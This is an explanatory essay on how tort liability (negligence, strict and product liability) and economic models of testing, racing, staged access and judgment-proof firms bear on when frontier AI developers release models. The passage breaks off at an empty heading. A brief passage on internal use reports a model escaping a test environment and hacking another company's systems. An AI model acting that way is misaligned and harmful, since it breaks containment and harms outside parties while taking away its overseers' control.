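# Does tort liability speed up or slow down the release of frontier AI models?

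## Tort law and the decision to release a model

Tort liability is the legal duty to compensate people one has wrongfully harmed, which they can enforce through private lawsuits. It covers almost any activity that endangers others, including the work of companies that build frontier AI models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at their time. A company releases a model by making it available to people outside the company, whether to selected users, to the public through an app or website, or as files that anyone can download. The United States has little regulation of such releases. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan, argues that until this changes, tort law will govern most of the risk by default.

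A company that must pay for the harm its models cause has a reason to release them later, because a hasty launch becomes more expensive. But liability also affects the launch date in other ways. Testing becomes more valuable, since it can prevent harm that the company would have to pay for, but also riskier, since plaintiffs can use the results against the company. Rivals face the same law, so a developer that pauses may fall less far behind than it feared. Some firms may leave the market or never enter it, which reduces the pressure on the rest to release quickly. A developer that knows what a court will accept as careful may launch sooner than one that has to guess.

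### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

A defendant is liable for negligence only if it took less care than a reasonable party would have. To judge what was reasonable, a court can compare the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would have prevented. Suppose a developer skips a $2 million test that would have removed a 1% chance of $500 million of harm. The expected harm is $5 million, which is more than the test costs, so skipping it was negligent. In symbols, omitting a precaution is negligent when B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm it would have removed, and L is the size of the harm. If the test had cost $8 million, skipping it would not have been negligent, and the victims would have had no negligence claim over the omission even if the harm occurred.

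The comparison between a precaution's cost and the expected harm it prevents applies to each additional step of care. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer facing a 2% risk of a $200 billion catastrophe. A basic safety programme costing $10 million would cut the risk to 1%, an advanced one costing $50 million to 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costing $200 million to 0.1%. Moving from the advanced programme to the comprehensive one would cost another $150 million and reduce expected harm by $800 million, so by this arithmetic a developer that stopped at the advanced programme would still be negligent.

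Real courts seldom have such figures, so they look to expert opinion, safety statutes and industry practice. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) notes that courts generally treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. But a company that follows industry custom can still be negligent. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case in which a tugboat owner breached its duty of care by not providing a working radio receiver, although most tugboats carried none. The court compared the cost of a radio with the value of the lost cargo. A test that several AI developers run before launch can therefore become close to a legal requirement for the others, and the whole industry can be negligent if it omits a reasonable precaution.

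Strict liability holds defendants liable for harm they cause, however careful they were. American courts apply it to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas or keeping wild animals. In the example above, a strictly liable developer would pay for the harm whether or not it ran the test, and whether the test cost $2 million or $8 million.

Product liability is the part of tort law that covers harm from defective products. Van der Merwe and colleagues call it a mixture of stricter and more negligence-like rules that varies from state to state, although it is often described as strict. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) lists the usual kinds of claim as defective design, defective manufacture, and a missing or ineffective warning. A claim that a chatbot encouraged a user to commit suicide would be about design. Ramakrishnan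 argues that such a chatbot probably has no manufacturing defect, because in law that term generally refers to a flaw in one item and not in the entire product line.

Punitive damages, which are added to compensation to punish or deter, matter particularly for testing. A developer that discovers a serious danger and launches anyway is in a worse position before a jury than one that never knew, and Ramakrishnan thinks that proof of such knowledge might well justify punitive damages. A developer could respond by fixing the dangers it finds or by looking less hard for them. Ramakrishnan regards the second response as one of the main defects of relying on liability alone, since society depends on developers to find out how dangerous their models are.

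### Causation and misuse by third parties

A plaintiff must also show causation, meaning that the defendant's conduct led to the injury in the way the law requires. This can be hard with AI. If a thief uses a model to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that a model was involved. Even if the victim knows, responsibility may be divided among the company that made the model, the cloud provider that hosted it, the business that built an agent on it and the user who gave the instruction. In 2025, California passed a statute that bars defendants from arguing in their defense that the AI acted autonomously.

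The most important causation defence for frontier developers is that someone else caused the harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a developer that releases a model without carefully checking how criminals could use it, and a criminal who then uses it to write a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. American courts now tend to treat the criminal's act as an "intervening cause" that frees the developer from liability only if the misuse was unforeseeable. Developers have publicly warned about misuse for years, so it would be awkward for them to call it unforeseeable. Yet foreseeability is a flexible standard, and some courts have shielded gun manufacturers from liability even for misuse that anyone could foresee.

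OpenAI has raised a defence of this kind in a Florida federal court, where a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known the shooter's plans and had no legal duty to warn anyone. If courts broadly accept such arguments, developers can expect to pay almost nothing in damages for misuse, however large the harm.

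### The damages bill as a price on risk

Liability can affect a launch long before anyone sues. A developer can estimate its future damages by multiplying the probability of harm, the chance that victims bring a successful claim, and the amount it would then have to pay. Without this expected expense, a developer would have little financial reason to consider external harm, which is harm to people who are neither the seller nor the buyer. Customers can refuse to buy a product they think is dangerous, but a hospital can't avoid being hacked by a stranger's AI agent that way.

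Suppose the developer in the $2 million test example is strictly liable. If every victim would sue and win, launching without the test adds $5 million to the developer's expected liability, so testing saves it $3 million overall. If victims would recover only 30% of their losses, skipping the test adds $1.5 million, which is less than the test costs. Delay can also make testing unprofitable. If the test takes a month and the developer would lose $4 million of profit to a rival in that time, testing costs $6 million in all, and the developer does better to launch untested even if every victim would sue and win. But if the rival has to run the same test, the delay might cost only $1 million in lost profit, which would bring the total to $3 million and make testing worthwhile again.

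Negligence mainly affects how carefully a developer releases a model, while strict liability also affects whether the developer releases it at all. Suppose a model would earn $4 million before liability, but has a 1% chance of causing $500 million of harm even after the developer has taken every reasonable precaution. Under negligence, the developer's expected liability is zero, at least if courts make no mistakes. Under strict liability it is $5 million, which exceeds the model's earnings, so the developer would not release it.

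In practice, the expected cost of liability is harder to estimate than this. Most viable claims settle before judgment, a final judgment can take years, and even innocent defendants pay legal fees. Bad publicity also deters companies, and some studies that Ramakrishnan cites find that it deters them more than damages do. The effect on a release also depends heavily on who in the company estimates the liability. Ramakrishnan observes that under negligence, a general counsel can tell the firm's leaders that careful testing will itself protect them in court, which gives lawyers and compliance staff more influence over the launch date.

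### The decisions that liability can change

A developer decides whether and when to release a model, how much to test it first, and whether to stage access by releasing it to selected users before everyone else. In 2026, Anthropic gave a model that was unusually good at hacking to those responsible for critical infrastructure, among others, before releasing it more widely. Developers also have reasons besides fear of lawsuits to stage access. OpenAI, for example, held back the larger versions of a language model in 2019, well before the first major batch of tort suits over such models.

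The developer also chooses between closed and open weights. The weights are the numbers that a model learned in training, and whoever has them can run and alter the model. With closed weights, users reach the model only through the developer's service, so the developer can watch for misuse, correct faults and block users. With open weights, anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take it back. A developer that expects to pay for harm therefore has a reason to keep the weights closed. But being able to correct faults after release also makes an early launch less risky, so the same developer may release a closed model sooner.

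The last option is to use the model internally without releasing it, as frontier developers already do to speed up their own research. Internal use can still harm outsiders. In July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Negligence law covers such an accident. Product liability generally doesn't, Ramakrishnan explains, because it depends on commercial sale or distribution. Many open-weight releases fall outside product liability for the same reason. A tougher product liability regime could therefore delay a model's public launch while leaving its internal use unaffected, or even encouraging it.

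A developer can move slower on one release decision and faster on another. If it is worried about lawsuits, it might postpone a consumer chatbot but sell the same model to businesses immediately, because the consumer market includes users in mental distress and brings more exposure to liability. It might also launch on schedule but change what the public gets, for example by making the model refuse to discuss drug doses. An observer who looked only at launch dates would miss most of these effects.

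### How far American law is settled

Tort law is mostly state law that judges make case by case, and there have been few cases about frontier models. According to Ramakrishnan, ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers. Even for negligence, courts largely haven't decided what a reasonable developer would do before a launch. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026), Eastland reports that few precedents define who pays for damage by rogue agents or how careful their developers must be. Negligence law also protects people mainly against physical injury and property damage, and covers purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan concludes that existing negligence doctrine gives a customer defrauded by a carelessly built AI sales agent no claim against the agent's developer.

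Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities seems unlikely to apply to AI developers. Courts rarely add activities to this category, and they usually decline to apply the doctrine to the maker of a dangerous object after the sale. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), law professor Ryan Calo doubts that courts will impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if the courts see AI as socially useful.

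The open question with the most money at stake is whether product liability law applies to AI. Courts have typically treated software as a service, not a product, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), and no state court has clearly resolved the matter. In 2025 a federal court in Florida treated Character.AI's chatbot app as a product, but only at the pleading stage, where a judge decides whether a claim may go ahead. The ruling also let claims proceed against a company that had supplied technology for the app, according to the law firm K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026). The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court will review the decision. A larger test is under way in California, where a court coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court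 Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Legislators may act before the courts settle the question, but their proposals conflict. A group of senators wants to make developers liable for misuse, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, while the White House wants to stop states from holding developers liable when third parties break the law, according to Tran's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* (2026).

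### Kinds of evidence

The law is too new for anyone to compare many frontier model releases under strong liability with many under weak liability, so the evidence has to come from several sources.

Economic models can show how a profit-seeking firm would respond to a liability rule and under which assumptions it would launch earlier or later, but not whether real firms meet those assumptions. Laboratory experiments test, with small stakes, whether people respond to liability as the models predict. Field studies test this for real companies, including some too poor to pay for the damage they might do. Statistical studies of new products can measure whether innovation rose or fell when liability changed, usually using patents, research spending or the number of products.

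The histories of vaccines, aircraft, cars and software give fuller accounts of what companies did when the law changed, including whether they withdrew or redesigned products, but prices, regulation and technology often changed at the same time as the law. The conduct of AI developers facing lawsuits is the most direct evidence and also the scarcest, and a safety feature introduced after a lawsuit may have had other causes. Surveys and statements from executives, lawyers and policymakers are weaker evidence of behaviour, but they show how much developers expect to pay in damages, which is the figure they weigh when deciding whether to launch.

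## Economic models of when a liable firm launches

A developer with a working AI model can launch it now or test it for longer. Testing reduces profit but removes some of the danger, and liability determines how much of any remaining harm the developer has to pay for. In most economic models of this choice, a firm that faces more liability tests for longer. But it may also abandon more products, and it is sometimes better off not testing at all.

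### A timing calculation

Suppose each month of delay costs a developer D in lost profit. If it launched immediately, its model would have a probability p of causing harm worth L. Testing reduces that probability at a steady rate k, so after t months it is p × e^(−kt). If k is 0.25, each month of testing removes about 22% of the remaining risk. The developer expects to pay a share s of the harm. This share is 1 if the developer must pay for all the harm, and lower if some victims can't prove their case or the developer can't afford the full damages.

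The developer wants to minimise the sum of its lost profit and its expected damages:

D × t + s × p × e^(−kt) × L

More testing is worthwhile as long as it reduces expected damages faster than it costs profit. The best moment to launch comes when the two rates are equal, which gives

t = (1/k) × ln(s × k × p × L / D)

If the result is negative, testing costs more than it saves from the start, and the developer should launch at once.

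Take a model with a 10% chance of causing $10 billion of harm, a delay cost of $50 million a month and a k of 0.25. The expected harm from an immediate launch is $1 billion. At first, testing reduces this at a rate of $250 million a month, which is five times the cost of delay. A developer that must pay for all the harm therefore tests for 6.4 months. By then it has lost $322 million in profit and still expects to pay $200 million in damages, so if it could earn less than $522 million from the model it would do better to drop it. The delay changes with the assumptions as follows:

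| Case | Months of testing | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pays for all the harm (s = 1) | 6.4 | 2% |
| Developer pays for half (s = 0.5) | 3.7 | 4% |
| Developer pays for a fifth (s = 0.2) | 0 | 10% |
| Pays for all, and testing works twice as fast (k = 0.5) | 4.6 | 1% |
| Pays for all, but a race doubles the cost of delay (D = $100 million) | 3.7 | 4% |
| Same race, with damages of twice the harm (s = 2) | 6.4 | 2% |

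If the developer tests at all, the risk at launch is D / (s × k × L). This risk doesn't depend on p, so a developer with a more dangerous model tests for longer but launches at the same level of risk. Halving the share of harm that the developer pays for doubles the risk it accepts.

The calculation also depends heavily on how good the tests are, because liability can't delay a launch for testing if nobody knows how to test for the danger. If k were only 0.05, testing would at first save just $50 million a month, no more than the cost of delay, and even a fully liable developer would launch at once.

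In the race, half of the $100 million that the developer loses each month goes to a rival that serves the same customers. If delay costs society only the other $50 million a month, the best delay for society is still 6.4 months, but a developer that pays only for the harm launches after 3.7 months. Doubling the damages corrects this, because delay costs the developer twice as much as it costs society. This is a simple version of an argument for punitive damages that two economists have worked out in more detail.

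### Racing for a market

Baumann and Heine's *Innovation, Tort Law, and Competition* models n identical firms racing to bring out the same product. The winner gets a patent and the whole market, and the others get nothing. Each firm chooses a hazard rate h, which is its chance per unit of time of finishing if nobody has finished yet. A firm with a hazard rate of 0.5 a year takes two years on average, and one with a rate of 1 takes one year.

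The faster a firm develops a product, the more it can expect to spend on the project in total. Baumann and Heine give the example of an early-1980s copier that Xerox developed on an accelerated schedule because of Japanese competition. Xerox found a faulty wiring part when the copier was already in pilot production, and the redesign forced it to replace manufacturing equipment at a cost of more than $1 million. A hurried product is also more likely to hurt someone, because the firm has had less time to find its faults.

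In this model the victims are the buyers. They can't observe how much a firm hurried, but they can guess, and they pay less for the product if damages won't fully cover the harm they expect. The winner has to pay the harm multiplied by a damages factor, γ. A factor of 1 means full compensation and anything above 1 means punitive damages. If all firms choose the same speed, each one's expected profit from the race is

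(h × π − c) / (r + n × h)

where π is the winner's profit after expected damages, c is what the firm spends on development per period and r is the interest rate. The n × h in the denominator is the combined speed of all the firms. The faster the others go, the less time a firm has in which to win.

In Baumann and Heine's model, every firm moves faster when it has more competitors, because a firm that expects its rivals to finish sooner has more reason to finish sooner itself. Higher damages slow every firm down, because each gain in speed then adds more to its expected damages. When one firm slows down, its rivals are under less pressure to hurry, so they slow down further.

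They also find that compensation alone leaves the race too fast. A firm that speeds up reduces its rivals' chances of winning, and it ignores this loss because someone else bears it. The damages factor that corrects the problem is

γ = 1 + ((n − 1) / ε) × (E / H)

where ε is the percentage by which the accident probability rises when speed rises by 1%, E is each firm's expected profit from the race and H is the expected harm from the product. With a single firm, γ is 1 and compensation is enough. Suppose instead that there are three firms, that ε is 2 and that each firm's expected profit is half the expected harm. Then γ is 1.5, so the winner should pay one and a half times the harm it causes.

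The winner-takes-all assumption fits frontier AI poorly. Several developers sell competing models, so a developer that finishes second loses only part of its market, which weakens the case for extra damages. Baumann and Heine also accept that damages can be lower where a regulator screens products effectively, or where one firm's innovation helps others to innovate.

A bigger problem is that courts don't use this formula to set punitive damages. Under the formula, firms would owe punitive damages whenever they race, even if nobody misbehaved, and the amount would depend on the number of competitors. American courts award them for bad conduct, and Baumann and Heine themselves describe the awards as more or less arbitrary. A developer that expects punitive damages only if it ignores a known danger doesn't expect to pay extra just for launching early.

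### Testing, launching and withdrawing

The race model ends when a firm launches, but real developers keep learning about a product after launch and can sometimes withdraw it. In *Regulation with Experimentation*, Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018) study a firm that can do both.

In this model, a product is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which. Everyone starts with the same estimate of the probability that it is good and revises that estimate as evidence arrives. Before the launch, evidence comes from tests that the firm pays for. After the launch, it comes free from the product's use, but a bad product harms society in the meantime.

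The best policy for society has three thresholds. The firm should abandon the product if the estimate falls to a low threshold and launch it if the estimate rises to a high one. After the launch, it should withdraw the product if the estimate falls to a third threshold between the other two. For example, the thresholds might be 30% for abandoning, 80% for launching and 45% for withdrawing. A product at 40% would then be too doubtful to keep on sale but still worth testing.

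In a model by Henry and colleagues, a firm with no liability and no regulator would launch immediately and never withdraw. Liability makes the firm pay a fixed amount for every month that a bad product stays on the market. Suppose a good product is worth $100 million a month to society, a bad one costs society $100 million a month, and the firm earns $40 million a month in either case. Full liability would charge the firm $140 million a month for a bad product, so it would lose $100 million a month, the same as society.

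The firm now bears all of the loss from a bad product but receives only 40% of the gain from a good one, so it abandons too many products, launches the rest too late and withdraws them too soon. If we ignore what the firm would learn by staying on the market, it needs to be 71% sure that the product is good to keep selling it, while continued sales would benefit society on average whenever that probability is above 50%.

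Suppose the charge is $80 million instead. The firm now gains $40 million from a good product and loses $40 million from a bad one, which is 40% of society's stake in each case. Because its gains and losses are in the same proportion as society's, it withdraws at exactly the right time. But it still pays the full cost of testing. If tests cost $5 million a month, that is 5% of society's stake and 12.5% of the firm's. The firm therefore tests too little, so it both gives up on doubtful products and launches promising ones too early.

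"Too early" here means earlier than would be best for society. The firm still launches later than it would with no liability. Raising the charge above $80 million makes it wait for stronger evidence, but also makes it abandon more products. Henry and colleagues find that the best charge is always below full liability when a good product benefits people other than the firm. The charge should be higher if the product looks promising from the start, since the main danger is then a hasty launch, and lower if the product looks unlikely to succeed and the firm might stop testing it.

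The prediction about withdrawal depends on harm building up month by month. Henry and colleagues also consider harm that arrives as a single event. In that case, liability doesn't lead the firm to withdraw, because the harm has already happened by the time the firm has to pay. An AI catastrophe could happen this way. A developer that has published a model's weights can't withdraw the model at all.

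### Lifting liability where public benefits are large

If a good product brings large benefits that the firm can't charge for, the firm may test too little even with no liability. Henry and colleagues argue that the law should then remove liability altogether and rely on a regulator that approves launches and orders withdrawals. They argue that the regulator should be somewhat lenient, so that firms have enough reason to keep developing and testing. Their argument supports preemption, in which federal law displaces state tort claims, for products with large public benefits. Their example is COVID-19 vaccines, which protected the wider economy as well as the people who received them. Several governments promised to indemnify the vaccine makers.

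For products with small public benefits, the paper recommends keeping liability to discourage excessive testing. A firm that wouldn't pay for the harm from a bad product has an incentive to keep testing a poor one in the hope of a lucky result that wins approval. Liability weakens that incentive, while the regulator handles launch and withdrawal.

An AI company could cite this argument in favour of immunity, since its models might speed up medical research or make other firms more productive. But the argument depends on a regulator with the power to approve each launch, and the United States has none for frontier models. If Congress removed liability without creating such a regulator, the same economic model predicts that the company would launch immediately and never withdraw the product. The argument also depends on the part of the benefits that the developer doesn't receive as revenue,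 rather than on their total size.

The two theories disagree about how damages should change with competition. In Baumann and Heine's model, more competition makes firms rush, so damages should be higher. Henry and colleagues conclude that damages should be lower, because more competition would reduce the firm's share of the benefits and weaken its incentive to test. But their model has only one firm, so it leaves out the risk of losing a race. Frontier developers are openly racing, so the effect Baumann and Heine describe seems likely to have the larger influence on launch dates.

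### Giving defenders early access

A launch can also happen in stages. Gans (2026), in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, considers an AI model that finds weaknesses in software, useful for both defence and attack. A bank and an attacker search the bank's software for unknown flaws. The bank repairs the ones it finds, while the attacker needs only one to break in. Policymakers can give the bank access to the model before the attacker gets it.

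In this setting, liability for a breach determines how hard the bank works to repair its software during the head start. Partial liability can be best, because an attacker who expects quick repairs will hurry to attack first, and the bank's additional spending on defence can then exceed the harm it prevents.

A longer head start justifies the same or higher liability, because the bank can do more of its work before the attacker gets access. If the head start is long enough, full liability is best, at least in the main case that Gans analyses, where the bank has few flaws to begin with. But a longer head start also delays access for everyone else. If wider access is very valuable, a shorter head start combined with weaker liability may be better. Depending on the numbers, the best policy is to withhold the model, to stage access or to release it to everyone immediately.

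A developer's liability therefore isn't enough to make staged access work. The early access that Anthropic gave critical infrastructure operators in 2026 makes others safer only if those operators repair their systems, and their own liability affects whether they do. Gans also finds that better tools for detecting flaws make staged access worthwhile in more situations, but don't necessarily mean the head start should be longer.

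### Developers who underestimate the danger

The economic models so far assume that the developer knows how risky its AI model is, or at least agrees with everyone else about the risk. Three economists dropped this assumption when they revised a paper, and their policy advice changed as a result.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) models a developer that chooses how novel its algorithm will be. More novelty makes the algorithm more useful but its effects on society more uncertain. The developer can release it to everyone immediately, or try it on a small group first and then decide. Without liability, the developer suffers from any harm only as one member of the public. In a society of 99 households and one developer, it would therefore release an algorithm without a trial even if the expected harm were 100 times the most that society should accept.

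In 2023 they concluded that full liability worked better than regulatory approval alone. A developer that had to pay for all the harm its algorithm caused would choose the right amount of novelty, run a trial when one was worthwhile and release the algorithm only if it was good for society. Under regulatory approval alone, developers would still create algorithms that were too novel and risky.

A developer whose liability is capped at its revenue would run too few trials, because the largest possible harms would barely affect its decision. Once a trial has revealed the harm, however, it would make good decisions about whether to launch, since it would earn nothing from an algorithm whose harm exceeds its revenue. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommended mandatory trials combined with liability, and saw it as an advantage that developers wouldn't need permission to launch.

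The May 2026 version, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), recommends compulsory trials followed by regulatory approval. This version assumes developers are more optimistic than the rest of society, so they expect to pay little in damages, and liability for actual harm doesn't deter them enough. In the extreme case, a developer certain that its algorithm is harmless will release it however strict the law is.

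Under the timing formula, a developer that estimates the risk at 4% when it is really 10% tests for only 2.8 months instead of 6.4, even if it must pay for all the harm. It launches believing the risk has fallen to 2%, when it is really 5%. A developer that estimates the initial risk at 2% doesn't test at all.

Damages of two and a half times the harm would restore the 6.4 months for the developer that puts the risk at 4%, but a court would need to know what the developer believed. Guerreiro and colleagues consider charging developers in advance for expected harm, adjusted for their beliefs. They run into the same problem, because developers would misreport their beliefs to pay less. A regulator doesn't need to know the developer's beliefs if it limits the number of users in a trial and then decides based on the results.

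Optimism only partly explains the change of conclusion. In the main 2026 model, the algorithm already exists, so the earlier objection that approval leaves developers free to choose overly novel designs doesn't apply. A regulator with its own biases or poor information would do worse than the one in the model. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that liability works well where developers understand the risks much better than regulators and the two don't disagree much.

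Optimism about risk can affect when AI models launch even if developers aren't optimistic on average. If several developers have similar models but different estimates of the danger, the one with the lowest estimate will tend to launch first. It is unclear whether developers are optimistic on average, since several of their leaders have warned publicly about catastrophic risks.

The trials in both versions are small releases. Guerreiro and colleagues give Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026, as an example. A liable developer in these models may give its first users access as early as a developer without liability would, and delay only the general release.

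### Passing liability on in fees

Many AI developers sell access to other businesses, which build products for the public. It may matter which of them the law holds liable. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency bears the cost and the provider pays nothing. The provider still has a reason to make the chatbot safer, because agencies will pay a higher fee for a safer one.

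In an appendix, Tsoy makes the provider liable for accidents. If this only moves existing liability from the agencies to the provider, spending on safety stays the same. The provider raises its fee to cover the damages it expects to pay, and the agencies accept the higher fee because they no longer pay those damages.

Liability that nobody bore before can increase or reduce spending on safety. It gives firms a reason to prevent accidents by making them more expensive, but it also makes the business less profitable, so firms sell less and have less to gain from improving the product. In Tsoy's equations, safety spending rises with two amounts multiplied together: the most a customer would pay minus the costs that safety training can't reduce, and the accident cost that it can reduce.

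Suppose the gap is 50 cents and the reducible cost is 2 cents, so their product is 100. New liability then adds 1 cent to the reducible cost and 5 cents to the costs that training can't reduce. The gap shrinks to 45 cents and the reducible cost rises to 3 cents, so the product becomes 135 and spending on safety rises. If the new liability had instead added 25 cents to the costs that training can't reduce, the product would be 25 × 3 = 75, and spending would fall.

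Tsoy doesn't model launch dates and leaves out catastrophic risks, so these results concern everyday errors. They still help in judging laws that would hold developers liable for what others do with their models. If a business customer would otherwise have paid for the harm, such a law may change little except the fee the developer charges. If the harm comes from a criminal who would never have paid, the law gives the developer a cost it had no reason to consider before. A developer that gives its weights away for free can't raise a fee to cover its liability.

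### When test results become evidence

Liability usually makes testing more attractive. The law and economics scholar Steven Shavell showed in 1992 that strict liability leads firms to acquire information about risk and prevent harm when they can get conclusive evidence at a fixed cost, according to *Regulation and responsible innovation* by Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus. The paper also reviews later studies that found less efficient results when tests might be inconclusive.

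Suppose an untested model has a 10% chance of causing $500 million of harm, so the developer's expected damages are $50 million. Testing the model and fixing the problems it reveals would cost $10 million and halve the risk, reducing expected damages to $25 million. The developer's total expected cost would then be $35 million, which is $15 million less than without testing. This incentive to test can reverse if knowing about a danger increases what the developer has to pay.

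Now suppose that, if harm occurs despite testing, the victims' lawyers obtain the test reports and the jury doubles the award because the developer knew about the danger. Expected damages after testing are then 5% of $1 billion, or $50 million, and the cost of testing brings the total to $60 million. By launching untested, the developer saves $10 million and launches sooner, although this doubles the risk of harm.

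The result depends on how well the repair works. If the repair reduced the risk to 1%, the developer would pay only $20 million in total, even with the doubled award, so it would test. Test reports are a serious legal problem mainly for a developer that finds dangers it can't fully remove. Frontier developers probably fit this description fairly well, since they can train a model to refuse dangerous requests but can rarely guarantee that it always will.

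The law can also remove the advantage of not testing. If the jury doubled the award against a developer that had skipped an obvious test, the untested launch would cost $100 million in expected damages and testing would again be cheaper. Drug liability shows how much the exact rule matters. Henry and colleagues report that drug makers in the United States are rarely liable unless they withheld information about a risk. In Britain, a maker has a defence if the science of the time wouldn't have enabled a producer to discover the defect, so the defence doesn't cover a company that could have discovered the defect but didn't look.

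Figueroa and colleagues find a similar problem with fines. In their model, a firm divides its resources between developing a product and investigating whether it is harmful, and anything it discovers becomes public. The regulator can act only after the launch. When the expected harm is moderate, the regulator allows a product whose harm is unknown, so discovering harm would only lead to a fine, and the firm doesn't investigate. When the expected harm is large, the regulator bans the product unless the harm is known. The firm could then save its product by investigating, but it still doesn't, because the fine would take all the profit.

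The firm investigates only if not knowing puts the product at risk and finding out still leaves the firm some profit. The penalties here are a regulator's fines rather than tort damages, but a developer deciding whether to run a test faces much the same choice. Investigation also uses resources that could have gone into the product. Figueroa and colleagues mention that OpenAI promised 20% of its computing resources to a team working on long-term risks, didn't provide them and later disbanded the team.

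In the model, competition makes each firm investigate less, because a firm that takes longer to investigate risks falling behind. Total investigation may still rise, since more firms are investigating and each one's discoveries become public. If developers keep their results secret for fear of lawsuits, this benefit of competition disappears.

### What decides the direction

Having to pay more for harm does not by itself make a firm launch sooner in any of these models. Liability speeds up a launch when it changes the firm's other incentives, most clearly when a developer skips a test because the results would increase the damages it owes. Liability would instead delay the launch only if testing reduced the danger enough to outweigh both its cost and the legal risk of knowing the results.

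The effect of liability also depends on what the developer can do after launch. If it can learn from a few users and withdraw the model cheaply, liability may lead it to start with a small release, possibly quite early. If it can't undo the release, as with open weights, it has to do all its learning before launch, and the same liability gives it a stronger reason to wait.

The models assume that rivals are equally liable. If American courts cannot reach a foreign developer, higher damages slow its American competitors and make the foreign developer more likely to win the race. The American developers then lose more by waiting, so liability delays them less than it would if the foreign developer were also liable.

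In Henry and colleagues' model, greater liability could shorten the average time to launch even though it makes a firm demand stronger evidence for each product. The products that take longest to launch are often those whose early test results were poor and then improved. A firm facing more liability abandons many of these, which removes slow launches from the average. Anyone who measures the effect of liability on launch dates therefore needs to count products abandoned before launch.

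None of these economists fitted a model to data on AI releases, so the size of any delay is unknown. The share of harm that a developer expects to pay for is especially uncertain, and is likely to be smallest for the worst accidents. In the timing example, a developer with $2 billion can pay for only a fifth of the $10 billion harm, and it launches without testing.

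## Models of firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause

A court can't collect more from a company than the company has, and under limited liability the owners normally lose only what they invested. Economists call a company judgment-proof if it can't pay in full for the harm it may cause. Even a very large company can be judgment-proof if it does something dangerous enough.

### The judgment-proof problem

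The standard model of such firms comes from Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. A firm decides how much care to take, x, and more care makes an accident less likely. If the firm is strictly liable, has assets y and could cause harm h, it chooses x to minimise

x + p(x) × min(y, h)

where p(x) is the probability of an accident and min(y, h) is the smaller of the firm's assets and the harm. Society would want the firm to minimise x + p(x) × h instead. Someone with $30,000 therefore treats a $100,000 accident exactly like a $30,000 one. In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, the law professor Gabriel Weil applies the point to AI: once an accident is large enough to bankrupt a developer, the developer has no financial reason to care how much larger it gets.

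A judgment-proof firm takes too little care and also takes up activities it should avoid altogether. Shavell imagines an electric utility with $100 million in assets that could build a nuclear power station capable of causing billions in losses. The utility may build it only because it would never have to pay those billions, and may then spend too little on safety.

### A trillion-dollar accident

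The timing formula shows how much this could matter for a frontier developer. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, k is again 0.25, and each month of delay costs the developer $500 million. The expected harm is $10 billion, and testing initially reduces it by $2.5 billion a month. A developer that could pay for all the harm would test for 6.4 months.

Now suppose the developer can lose at most $50 billion. If it launches immediately, it expects to lose $500 million in damages, and testing would at first reduce this by $125 million a month. Each month of delay costs four times that reduction, so the developer launches immediately. Testing is worth the delay only for a developer with more than $200 billion to lose.

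A developer worth $50 billion would lose $50 billion whether the court awarded $1 trillion or $2 trillion. The punitive damages that slow a race in Baumann and Heine's model therefore work only on firms that can pay them.

The developer would also release models that it should drop. Suppose this model would earn $4 billion. A developer that had to pay for all the harm would abandon it, because even the best schedule would cost $5.2 billion in lost profit and expected damages. The developer with $50 billion would launch immediately and expect to keep $3.5 billion.

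### Negligence and firms with limited assets

Shavell finds that the problem is less severe under negligence, because a firm that takes enough care owes nothing. Under strict liability, taking more care only reduces the firm's chance of having to pay.

Suppose courts considered 6.4 months of testing reasonable in the trillion-dollar example. Under strict liability, a developer with $400 billion to lose would test for 2.8 months, at a cost of $1.4 billion, and expect to lose $2 billion in damages, for a total of $3.4 billion. Under negligence, it could test for the full 6.4 months at a cost of $3.2 billion and owe nothing. Because that is slightly cheaper, it would meet the standard.

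| What the developer can lose | Months of testing, strict liability | Months of testing, negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0 | 0 |
| $200 billion | 0 | 0 |
| $300 billion | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| $400 billion | 2.8 | 6.4 |
| $500 billion | 3.7 | 6.4 |
| $1 trillion | 6.4 | 6.4 |

*Judgment proofness under four different precaution technologies* (Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest, 2005) compares several remedies and also favours a negligence rule, although the best level of damages depends on whether the firm can make accidents rarer, smaller or both. But the benefit of a negligence rule depends on developers knowing what courts will consider reasonable, and the rule doesn't stop a careful developer from releasing a model that is still too dangerous after testing.

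### Spending money that victims would otherwise get

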